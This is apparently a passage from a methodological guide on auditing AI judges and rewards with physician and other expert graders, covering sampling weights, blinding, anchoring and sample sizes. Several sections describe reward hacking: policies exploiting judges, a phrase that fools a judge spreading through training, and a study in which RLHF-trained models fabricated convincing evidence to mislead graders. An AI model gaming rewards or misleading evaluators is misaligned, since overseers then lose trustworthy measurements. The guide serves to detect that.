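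estimated errors = (20 × 20) + (2 × 160) = 720

weighted error rate = 720 / 10,000 = 7.2%

The general formula covers any number of strata, and overlapping draws too:

weighted rate = (e₁/π₁ + e₂/π₂ + …) / (1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + …)

Here e is 1 if the judge was wrong on a graded output and 0 if not, and π is that output's inclusion probability. The primary number in the developer's plan is the share of credit that physicians reject. To estimate it, each e becomes the rubric weight that the judge wrongly credited in that answer, and each 1 in the denominator becomes the total rubric weight that the judge credited in that answer.

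The 7.2% estimates how often the judge is wrong across everything the policy now produces. The developer can compare it with the same figure at another checkpoint, even if the second audit splits the sample differently. The 14.7% can't be compared this way because it depends on the split. If the physicians had graded 75 outputs from each group and found the same error rates, it would have been 12%, even though the judge was the same. It measures only how many errors the physicians found per output graded, which matters to someone collecting examples of mistakes to study.

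The 20% error rate among top-scoring outputs is probably a better guide than either to what training will do next. The top-scoring fifth of the pool contains an estimated 400 of the 720 errors, and the policy is learning to produce more answers like the ones in that fifth.

Unweighted figures are acceptable if the reader knows what they describe. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark for scientific reasoning, had experts check its AI judge on 135 items per score. The items, 15 from each of nine models, were spread evenly over the judge's possible grades. The experts saw neither the judge's grade nor the model's name. The paper states that the figures describe the judge's reliability on this deliberately mixed sample, not its average agreement with experts across the benchmark.

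The weighted rate can be unbiased even when the strata predict errors poorly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divided a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, which was often a poor guide to whether the answers were right. Their estimate of its accuracy was still unbiased, because they drew at random within each stratum and weighted the strata by size. The method fails when someone chooses outputs in a way that gives them no known inclusion probability, such as when a physician swaps a dull case for a more interesting one or the developer adds a few answers that looked suspicious. Those outputs belong in a separate list that does not count towards the rate.

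Sampling some strata at higher rates than others can make the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 200 answers by GPT-5.5 to multiple-choice questions with known answers. When they took equal numbers from each confidence stratum, which left too few labels for the large strata, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they sampled in proportion to the size of the strata, the typical error fell to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 points for the best possible allocation.

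In the 10,000-output example, the penalty is milder. A proportional split would assign 30 gradings to top-scoring outputs and 120 to the rest:

| Split of 150 gradings (top-scoring / other) | Typical error in the overall rate | Typical error in the top-scoring rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 30 / 120 | 2.0 points | 7.3 points |

The uneven split is a reasonable choice here because it makes the estimate much more precise where training pressure is highest and only slightly less precise overall. However, it makes the overall rate sensitive to a few gradings. One more error among the 50 ordinary outputs would raise the overall estimate by 1.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for one more among the 100 top-scoring outputs.

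*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in strata where an AI judge predicts human ratings well. Developers should be careful with this advice during training, because the policy may next learn to exploit the judge in a stratum where the judge did well at the last checkpoint. The review rate in such a stratum can be low, but it should never be zero, and very low rates also cause problems. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, a study of how AI models classify charitable grants, Koomullil (2026) found that sampling texts only according to their predicted error produced margins of error that were too narrow. Setting a minimum inclusion probability for every text helped.

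### Rehearsing the pressure before training

Before training starts there are no optimized outputs to audit, but the developer can produce some with best-of-n sampling. The untrained policy writes n answers to each prompt, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that choosing the top-scoring answer can make reward hacking worse if the reward is flawed. This is useful in an audit before training because the chosen answers show which flaws a search for high scores brings out.

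With 150 gradings, the developer could use 75 prompts with 16 answers each. For each prompt, physicians would grade the answer the judge scored highest and one chosen at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If several answers tie for the highest score, the developer should choose one of them at random. If the judge is wrong on 8% of the random answers and 20% of the top-scored ones, selection alone has more than doubled the error rate, and the developer has learned this before paying for a training run.

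Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, ran a best-of-n test with human experts' grades as the reference. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems. Three experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. Two of them graded half the proofs for each problem and settled their differences by discussion. The judge under test, ProofGrader, also uses o3. It reads a reference solution and a marking scheme, grades each proof five times and takes the median.

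| Who picks the best of 16 proofs | Average expert score of the picks (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| o3 marking each proof correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human oracle (the proof with the highest expert score) | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary judge's picks and the best possible picks. The binary judge gives every proof it accepts the same grade, so it cannot rank a complete proof above an incomplete one that it also accepted. Because experts had scored all 16 candidates, not just the winners, Ma and colleagues could also calculate the result for any smaller n by drawing subsets. ProofGrader's picks kept improving as n grew, but some methods that compared proofs in pairs showed signs of getting worse at larger n. A rehearsal should look for this decline.

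A judge that does well at n = 16 can still fail in training. Best-of-n picks from n samples of the untrained policy, so it can make any given answer at most n times as likely. Suppose one answer in 10,000 opens with a phrase that always fools the judge. With n = 16, at most about 16 picks in 10,000 will contain it, so physicians grading 75 picks have roughly an 89% chance of seeing none. In training, each update builds on earlier ones, so the phrase can become more common with every step until nearly every answer contains it.

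A standard measure of how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. For best-of-n, it cannot exceed

log n − (n − 1)/n

according to the earlier work cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.84 for n = 16 and only 5.91 for n = 1,000, so the pressure grows very slowly as the developer buys more samples. Training has no comparable ceiling unless the developer adds one.

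Ma and colleagues inspected proofs that ProofGrader had overrated. Some copied the structure of the marking scheme, and others used advanced techniques to support a false central claim. A policy could learn to do either, so a poor result in the rehearsal is a good reason to repair the judge before training. A good result only rules out flaws that the untrained policy already exposes fairly often.

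### Grading what the checker accepted and what it rejected

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) audited outputs from trained policies in mathematics. They removed one condition from each theorem so that it was no longer true, and trained a four-billion-parameter model to produce counterexamples. An AI model wrote a separate Python program for each altered theorem to check whether the counterexample worked. These programs, rather than an AI judge, supplied the reward, but the problem of choosing which outputs to audit is the same.

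They considered auditing the code of these programs and decided against it. Many used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory and correct on the cases that came up, so a verdict on the code would have been slow and subjective. Instead, one of the researchers, who had graduate training in the relevant areas, judged 177 counterexamples that the trained models had written for test problems:

| Checker's decision | Outputs graded | Human grader agreed |
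|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 |

The headline agreement figure of 97.7% is unweighted. Weighting accepted and rejected outputs differently would change it little, because agreement was 98.0% on accepted outputs and 97.4% on rejected ones.

The rejected outputs were worth including even though only two of the rejections were disputed. In one, the altered theorem was still true and the model had correctly said that it had no counterexample, but the program marked the answer as a failure because it required one. In the other, the task's format description had misled the model about how to write a valid answer. Both faults were in the training tasks, not the checking programs, and a sample of only accepted outputs would have missed them.

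Zouak and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking, but their sample could easily have missed a habit specific to one model. The 177 outputs came from four repetitions of three training methods, an average of about 15 per repetition of each method, and 31 came from models that had been trained to imitate examples but not yet trained with the reward. A developer auditing a single run should draw the whole sample from that run. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that one grader and 177 decisions give only a coarse estimate of the error rate.

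### When AI models choose what the physicians see

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to decide which cases physicians should review. It audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a clinical score, such as the risk of stroke. The benchmark's reference answers came partly from GPT-4, and developers use them as training rewards, so a wrong reference answer does the same kind of harm as a wrong verdict from an AI judge.

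Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recomputed each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original. In most cases, a new answer counted only if at least four of the five runs agreed on it. This procedure flagged 286 items, either because the new answer differed from the original by more than 5% or because the runs indicated that the question could not be answered from the notes. Three physicians then recomputed 50 of these items, one physician per item, mostly without seeing either answer. The physician's answer agreed with the original on 10 of the 50 items and with the new answer on 37.

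This method was very effective at finding errors. Physicians disagreed with 40 of the 50 original answers they checked, probably far more than a random draw would have turned up. The corrections also improved training. A model that Ye and colleagues trained on the new answers reached 51.9% accuracy on the physicians' 50 items, compared with 38.4% for an identical model trained on the originals.

This way of choosing outputs is much weaker as a measurement of the error rate. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original answers are probably wrong, the share that the agents flagged. But physicians agreed with a fifth of the flagged originals they checked. If that held for all 286 flagged answers, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Even this is uncertain, because the 50 items they checked came from a list ranked by how strongly the two answers to each item disagreed,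 so the original answers to those items may be wrong more often than the other flagged answers.

No physician checked any of the 761 unflagged items. To compare the original answers with the new ones, Ye and colleagues assumed that the originals were all correct on these items. This assumption favors the originals, so the comparison is conservative, but it doesn't show how many unflagged answers are wrong. They also treated the old and new answers as nearly identical on all 761 items, although the agents had failed to agree on 160 of them. Those 160 are hard cases, and some should have gone to the physicians.

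The agents could also all make the same mistake. On 13 of the 50 items, the physician disagreed with the agents' consensus answer. Some of those items were ambiguous, and physicians make mistakes too, but five runs of one model will tend to misread a scoring rule in the same way, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier pass, in which the agents reviewed the originals directly, had flagged almost the same share of items (26.6%). Since the same model did both, the similarity is weak evidence that either figure is right.

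Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known preference. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged 0.56. A common formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

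effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for nine judges from seven model families on tasks with 100 human annotations per item.

Rubric judges also often make the same errors as one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used nine sets of human-graded outputs, one of them from HealthBench. They looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that grades criteria without writing text. When three inexpensive language models graded the same cases, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, whereas about 50% would have done so if the errors were independent. Larger models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Some of these errors may actually be mistakes in the human grades, but probably not most.

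For an audit during training, the most dangerous mistake is one that the policy, the judge and the panel of models all make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with two models, where a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. If all the models have learned an outdated dose, the policy recommends it, the judge rewards it and the panel doesn't dispute it, so physicians who grade only disputed outputs will never see it.

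A more varied panel reduces the risk. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The small models were much less accurate, but this matters little when the panel only selects outputs for physicians to grade, because a false alarm wastes only one grading, while an error that no model flags goes unseen.

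The more reliable protection is to have physicians grade some outputs that nobody disputes. Koomullil did this with the charitable grants, using non-specialist readers. Three language models labelled 121,070 descriptions of grants' purposes, and people read 651 of them, sampled with known probabilities from strata that included descriptions on which all three models agreed. All three models were wrong on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Eight ways of predicting how much money went to research gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction using the human sample, the totals agreed to within $0.4 billion.

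The same step would have taken little extra work for MedCalc-Bench. Suppose physicians had also recomputed 50 of the 761 unflagged answers, drawn at random, and found 3 wrong. That rate would suggest the agents had missed about 46 errors among the 761.

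## Choosing, briefing and blinding the experts

Once the medical developer has drawn its 150 answers, it needs physicians whose verdicts are more reliable than the judge's. A medical licence doesn't guarantee this. Even a good physician can miss an error when working outside their specialty, reading in a hurry, or knowing that the judge approved the answer.

### Whom to recruit

The developer should match each prompt to an expert in its subject, rather than just assemble a varied panel. A general practitioner can judge most patients' questions, but perhaps not one about the side effects of a new cancer drug. The developer can sort the prompts by specialty and let physicians decline any answer outside their field. Guidelines and drug names differ between countries, so the physicians should also practise where the assistant's users live.

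In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman (2025) describes a protocol in which three doctors compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from medical models made by John Snow Labs, the authors' employer. The doctors were a professor of pathophysiology, a neurologist with a year of clinical practice, and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. All three graded every task regardless of specialty, and they often chose "neutral" in specialized areas. Kocaman suspects that the panel's expertise was too narrow. Because "neutral" can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the grader can't tell, a grading form needs a separate option for "outside my field". The protocol's fourth option, "none", is worth copying because it lets a doctor reject both answers instead of choosing the less bad one.

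Jurisdiction matters most when choosing lawyers. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built *BenGER*, a benchmark of German exam cases with a rubric that follows the German method of applying each element of a statute to the facts. They warn against transferring its scores to other legal systems. Their blind graders were mostly at about the level of the first state examination, which comes before two years of practical training. That may be enough for marking exam answers, but an assistant for practising lawyers needs graders who have handled such matters themselves. Graders must also be able to recognize a defensible argument for a conclusion they would not have reached.

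Mathematicians do not need a licence, and the validity of a proof does not depend on the country. But few people can follow a proof outside their own area closely enough to find a subtle gap, so publications in the relevant subfield are better evidence of competence than a degree.

The experts should also be independent of the people who wrote the rubric. Someone who wrote a criterion knows what it was supposed to require and may not notice that its wording requires something else. Nagl and colleagues had the writer of each case grade the solutions to it, but excluded those grades when measuring agreement between graders. The case writers could grade blind only in areas of law other than their own. In a medical audit, the people who wrote the rubric can explain unclear criteria before grading starts, but they should not give the overall grades that test whether the rubric captures quality.

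Independence from the training team is harder to establish. The CLEVER article describes its doctors as external hires in one place and as employees in another, and says that they had worked with the company before. The doctors compared clinical summaries for factual accuracy and preferred the company's small model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. The article declares no conflicts of interest. The doctors didn't know which model had written each answer, which reduces the risk of favouritism. Kocaman still recommends fully independent teams for future work. If the medical developer wants outsiders to trust its audit, it should have another organization recruit and pay the physicians.

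### How QEDBench set up its panel

The best example for such a panel to follow comes from mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people to grade university-level proofs written by AI models. Each grader had taken doctoral coursework, was working towards a doctorate or held one, and graded only problems in fields where they had published. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten fields, including graph theory and complex analysis, and produced more than 1,300 proofs.

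Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They used six grades from 0 to 1, where 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 means only a gap in the exposition. They had to justify each grade and mark the errors in the proof itself. They were told to give any complete proof full credit, even if its approach differed from the reference solution's. The work took more than 1,000 hours, which would be about 23 minutes per grading if two experts had read every proof.

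Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Three of them show the range:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of the proofs failed by experts that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. A developer who compared only the pass rates would therefore think this judge was nearly perfect.

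The direction of the errors depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick graded 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max graded 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accepted routine steps that the judges penalized for not being spelled out. A medical audit could find a similar split between, for example, emergencies and questions about diet, which is another reason to use experts suited to each.

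Specialists supplied the reference, but the models that wrote the proofs had not been trained against these judges, so the figures don't show how much training would change the error rates. The panel was also not independent of the rubrics, because GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them and the experts then revised them to match their own way of grading. That is reasonable for testing whether a judge grades as these experts do, but it can't show that other mathematicians would accept the rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro was also the judge that matched the experts best across the widest range of fields. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges barely favoured proofs from their own model family, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from grading with a rubric the judge had drafted.

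### What the briefing should cover

The experts in QEDBench were supposed to accept steps that a specialist would consider trivial. But they often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to skip the central part of a derivation, which is enough to turn a pass into a fail. Some of the judges' apparent leniency may therefore be due to the experts being stricter than their rubric.

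Practice items can expose such differences before they affect the results. The medical developer could have all its physicians grade the same ten answers from outside the audit sample, then discuss where they differed. If one physician accepts "see a doctor soon" as an emergency referral and another doesn't, the developer has to decide which reading of the rubric is correct and write it down. Including some answers with known errors would also show whether a physician can find them. After the practice round, the physicians should not discuss answers until they have submitted their grades.

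Experts should explain each rejection in writing and either locate the error or note what is missing. For the half-warning about ibuprofen, a physician might write "mentions blood pressure, omits kidney damage". This lets the developer check a surprising verdict and shows whoever repairs the judge what the judge missed. Acceptances need similar evidence, such as the sentence in the answer that meets the criterion. If only rejections required an explanation, a tired physician could save work by accepting, and the audit would undercount false positives.

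Physicians should be allowed to consult guidelines and drug databases, as they would at work, and lawyers should be allowed to consult statutes and cases. But the developer should forbid chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, because they may share the judge's errors and introduce them into the reference.

Experts also need enough time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how people with limited time graded a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a model that imitates people's ratings. For questions about a long story, 35 people recruited online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer. For computer programs, ten students had ten minutes. The graders practised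 first, earned more for correct verdicts, saw each question only once, and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

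Training hardly made the answers more correct. The graders put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's. When the trained models gave wrong answers, they argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests the graders wrote.

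In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The model being trained saw only the start of each story, which for 86–88% of the questions was too little to determine the answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. In another run, they kept the newer setup but cut the text again. Accuracy hardly improved, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human grading.

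In Wen and colleagues' study, human graders accepted more wrong answers when the model had been trained with a reward model that never saw the story. I would no longer cite this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but it is still a useful warning for an audit, because a reward judge that can't check medical facts has much the same weakness. None of the graders were specialists, so nobody knows how much better physicians with ample time would do. The medical developer should set no fixed time limit per answer and record how long each grading takes, since a long answer approved in 40 seconds probably deserves a second reading.

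### What the graders should not know

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a grade. Six things need attention:

| Possible influence | How it could distort the audit | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict and reasoning | Physicians move towards the judge's view and miss its errors | Leave both off the grading form |
| The judge's score | A high score suggests that there is little to find | Hide it, and don't sort answers by score |
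| The checkpoint | Physicians may expect later answers to be better | Replace it with a random code |
| The model's identity | A model's reputation, or loyalty to its maker, affects the grade | Remove names and the model's descriptions of itself |
| Other graders' marks | Two opinions turn into one | Show them only after both physicians have submitted |
| The order of the answers | Tired physicians read less carefully, and a poor answer makes the next one look good | Shuffle separately for each physician, and randomize which answer in a pair comes first |

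The experts must also not know which group an answer was sampled from. A physician who knows that an answer is top-scoring, or that an AI panel disputed it, can guess at the judge's verdict.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly a visible verdict can influence specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

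*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that AI suggestions swayed participants' assessments in pathology, especially under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the suggestions less, although experience may also lead people to ignore good advice. In an audit, the same influence would lead physicians to overturn fewer of the judge's wrong verdicts, making the judge look better than it is.

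In Nagl and colleagues' legal protocol, graders received three solutions to each of 15 cases, one by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by an AI model. Three people graded each solution without knowing its origin. The medical developer could similarly mix in some answers from the untrained policy or from physicians, so that its graders can't assume that every answer comes from the latest checkpoint. These extra answers would not count towards the judge's error rate.

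Kocaman warns that researchers can credit results to the wrong model if they match the random codes to the wrong rows of data. Someone who neither grades the answers nor trains the model should keep the key to the codes, and should check a few answers against their original files before anyone calculates the results.

### When the answer itself gives the model away

Removing model names from answers doesn't hide each model's style. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge wrote much longer answers than the untrained model, so a physician comparing the two could usually tell them apart by length. In Nagl and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 4 averaged 691 words per case and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,355. Headings, bulleted lists and stock phrases can identify a model just as easily.

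If the developer made the answers look alike before grading, this would remove some of what the physicians are supposed to judge. A bold warning to call an ambulance may be the most useful line in an answer, and putting it in plain text would make it easier to miss. Shortening a long answer may remove a sentence that meets a criterion, or the padding that makes the answer hard to use. Having an AI paraphrase the answers could correct errors or introduce new ones.

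Leaving the style alone is also risky, since graders may reward the appearance of rigour. In QEDBench, the AI judges Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical formatting, though the correlations were weak, at 0.16 and 0.17. People might have a similar bias. CLEVER's doctors preferred the company's model on conciseness, and Kocaman says that the model's training for brevity may explain this. Blinding couldn't have removed that advantage, which is a legitimate one if doctors need short answers.

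A reasonable compromise is to show each answer as a user would see it and remove only the names, file details and descriptions of the model. To test whether formatting affects the grades, the developer can have different physicians regrade a random subset of the answers in plain text. If many verdicts change on criteria unrelated to presentation, the formatting probably influenced the graders.

The developer can test the blinding by asking physicians to guess which answer in each pair came from the later checkpoint and to explain their guesses. It should ask only after all the grading is finished, because the question would prompt them to look for clues. With 75 pairs, chance alone would give about 37 or 38 correct guesses on average, and 47 or more only about 2% of the time.

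If the physicians often guess correctly, they may have recognized a model's style, or they may have assumed that the better answer was the newer one and been right about which was better. Their reasons help to tell these apart. "It has the usual long disclaimer" means that they recognized the style, while "it gets the dose right" doesn't. The developer can also check how often the rule "the longer answer is newer" is correct. If it holds for 90% of pairs, the blinding is weak whatever the physicians guess, and the developer should report the results separately for pairs of similar length. Such pairs may be unusual, so their results should only supplement the main result.

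### Using an AI critique without anchoring the experts

Showing experts an AI model's critique can help them catch errors they would otherwise miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people who reviewed code with help from an AI critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than the critic did by itself. However, their critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. A critique would probably also save experts time, for example by directing a physician to the paragraph of a 2,000-word answer that contradicts a guideline.

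The argument against showing experts the critique is that it also acts as a suggestion, and the radiologists' example shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts. Adding an explanation may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice, that people defer more when a claim is harder to check, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. A critique is therefore likely to sway physicians most when they work outside their specialty.

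The content of the critique matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had non-specialist online workers check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model. Some saw only search results and quotations from web pages, supplied by an AI assistant, while others also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. On the sentences about which the assistant was least confident, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but made workers less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

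These benefits disappeared once the workers had gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Full assistance, which included the verdict and a confidence score, now made them less accurate. Specialists may resemble the practised workers more than the new ones, so a critique may not help a developer's physicians.

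The medical developer can get most of the benefit by having physicians grade each answer before they see a critique of it. The form locks this first mark and then shows the critique. The physician can enter a revised mark but has to give a reason, and the developer keeps both marks. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues review suggests that deciding before seeing AI advice can reduce over-reliance on it, although some physicians may then defend their first mark too stubbornly.

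The critique should come from a different model than the judge. It should point to a passage and quote a source, without giving a verdict or a confidence score. It should question some of the physician's rejections as well as the acceptances, because otherwise the revisions could only make the judge look worse.

Recording both marks also lets the developer estimate how many revisions reflect real errors. In the earlier example, physicians rejected 270 of the 1,800 criteria that the judge had credited, or 15%. Suppose the critic objects to 200 of the criteria they accepted, and they now reject 60 of those. If their earlier rejections stand, the rejection rate rises to 330 in 1,800, or 18.3%. Suppose the developer also mixes in 50 plausible objections that another physician has confirmed to be false, and the panel gives in to 5 of them, or 10%. Even if all 200 of the critic's objections were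 false, giving in to 10% of them would explain only about 20 of the 60 changes. At least 40 or so therefore probably reflect real errors, which puts the rejection rate between about 17% and 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

The developer should decide before grading starts which mark supplies the audit's primary number. The first mark is the safer choice because no AI model has influenced it, even though it will miss some errors. The developer can report the revised rate separately and send the confirmed errors straight to whoever is repairing the judge.

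## How many outputs and experts, and what they cost

The medical developer's plan sets two rules for the judge. The share of its credit that physicians reject, plus the margin of error, must not exceed 20%, and the judge must never give credit for a missing emergency referral. The number of answers physicians must read depends on which rule the developer is testing and how close the judge is to breaking it.

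### From a decision to a number of outputs

For the emergency rule, suppose physicians read 60 answers in which the judge credited a referral, and find a referral in every one. If the judge's true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of outputs. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 outputs without an error, and no sample could show that the judge never makes this error. If 2% of the credited referrals were missing, a sample of 60 would still show no errors about 30% of the time.

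When physicians do find errors, the developer can use the Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions. For an observed error rate r in n outputs, its two ends are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the judge was wrong on 15 of 150 randomly drawn answers, the observed rate is 10% and the interval runs from 6.2% to 15.8%.

A simpler formula is good enough for rough planning. To estimate a rate r to within a margin m, the developer needs about

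n = z²r(1 − r) / m²

outputs. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.05², or about 139.

However, 139 outputs would not be enough to show that the rate is below 15%, even if physicians observed exactly 10%. The upper end of the Wilson interval drops to 15% only at 196 outputs. And if the judge's true rate is 10%, about half of all audits will observe more than that by chance, so a sound judge would fail half the time. To give a judge with true rate r an 80% chance of passing a limit L, the developer needs about

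n = [(1.96√(L(1 − L)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r))) / (L − r)]²

With the limit at 20% and one verdict per output, this gives:

| Judge's true error rate | Outputs for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42 |
| 10% | 108 |
| 12% | 175 |
| 15% | about 470 |

With 150 outputs, the developer can expect to show that a judge meets the rule if its error rate is about 11% or lower. A judge with a 15% error rate also meets the rule, but proving it would take three times the budget.

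Comparing two checkpoints can take many answers. If physicians prefer the newer checkpoint's answer in 45 of 75 pairs, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 70%. Because that range includes 50%, training may not have improved the answers at all. Ruling this out at the same 60% preference rate would take 97 pairs, or 194 answers.

Larger samples bring diminishing returns because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians at the Mayo Clinic classified 1,285 exchanges between patients and an AI assistant. The judge's accuracy was 93.4%, with a confidence interval from 92.0% to 94.7%. With 150 exchanges, less than an eighth as many, the margin would have been about 4 points on each side instead of 1.4.

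### Criteria on the same answer are not independent

Checking more criteria in the same answer adds less evidence than checking more answers, because the judge's errors tend to come in groups. A fluent but mistaken account of a drug may lead it to misjudge the criteria for dose, side effects and alternatives together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this grouping. It is 0 if errors on the same answer are no more alike than errors on different answers, and 1 if the judge is always right or always wrong about a whole answer. The formula for the effective number of AI judges also applies to verdicts on the same answer. If physicians check 8 criteria in each of 150 answers and ρ is 0.2, the 1,200 verdicts are worth 1,200 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 500 independent ones. Checking 20 criteria per answer would raise this only to 625, and no number of criteria could raise it above 750. Checking 8 criteria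 in each of 300 answers would raise it to 1,000.

Ratings of answer quality suggest the correlation could be substantial. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians rate AI-written summaries of patients' notes on nine attributes, such as accuracy and usefulness. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely ratings rise and fall together, was 0.879. With nine attributes, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.45 between any two. The researchers deliberately made some summaries bad, which probably raised this figure. The figure also describes the quality of the summaries, not the errors of a judge.

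Errors can also cluster in a few cases. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons rated AI-written summaries from 1 to 5 and gave the lowest mark for correctness 17 times. Fourteen of those marks went to cases that seemed to share one kind of mistake, a wrong date after surgery.

For the medical developer, the correlation could decide the audit. In the earlier example, they rejected 270 of 1,800 credited criteria, or 15%, with 12 credited criteria per answer. If every criterion has the same weight, the margin of error depends on ρ as follows:

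| Intraclass correlation | Effective verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 13.4–16.6% |
| 0.2 | 563 | 12.0–18.0% |
| 0.5 | 277 | 10.8–19.2% |
| 1 | 150 | 9.3–20.7% |

The judge stays under the 20% limit in all but the last case, which is an extreme one.

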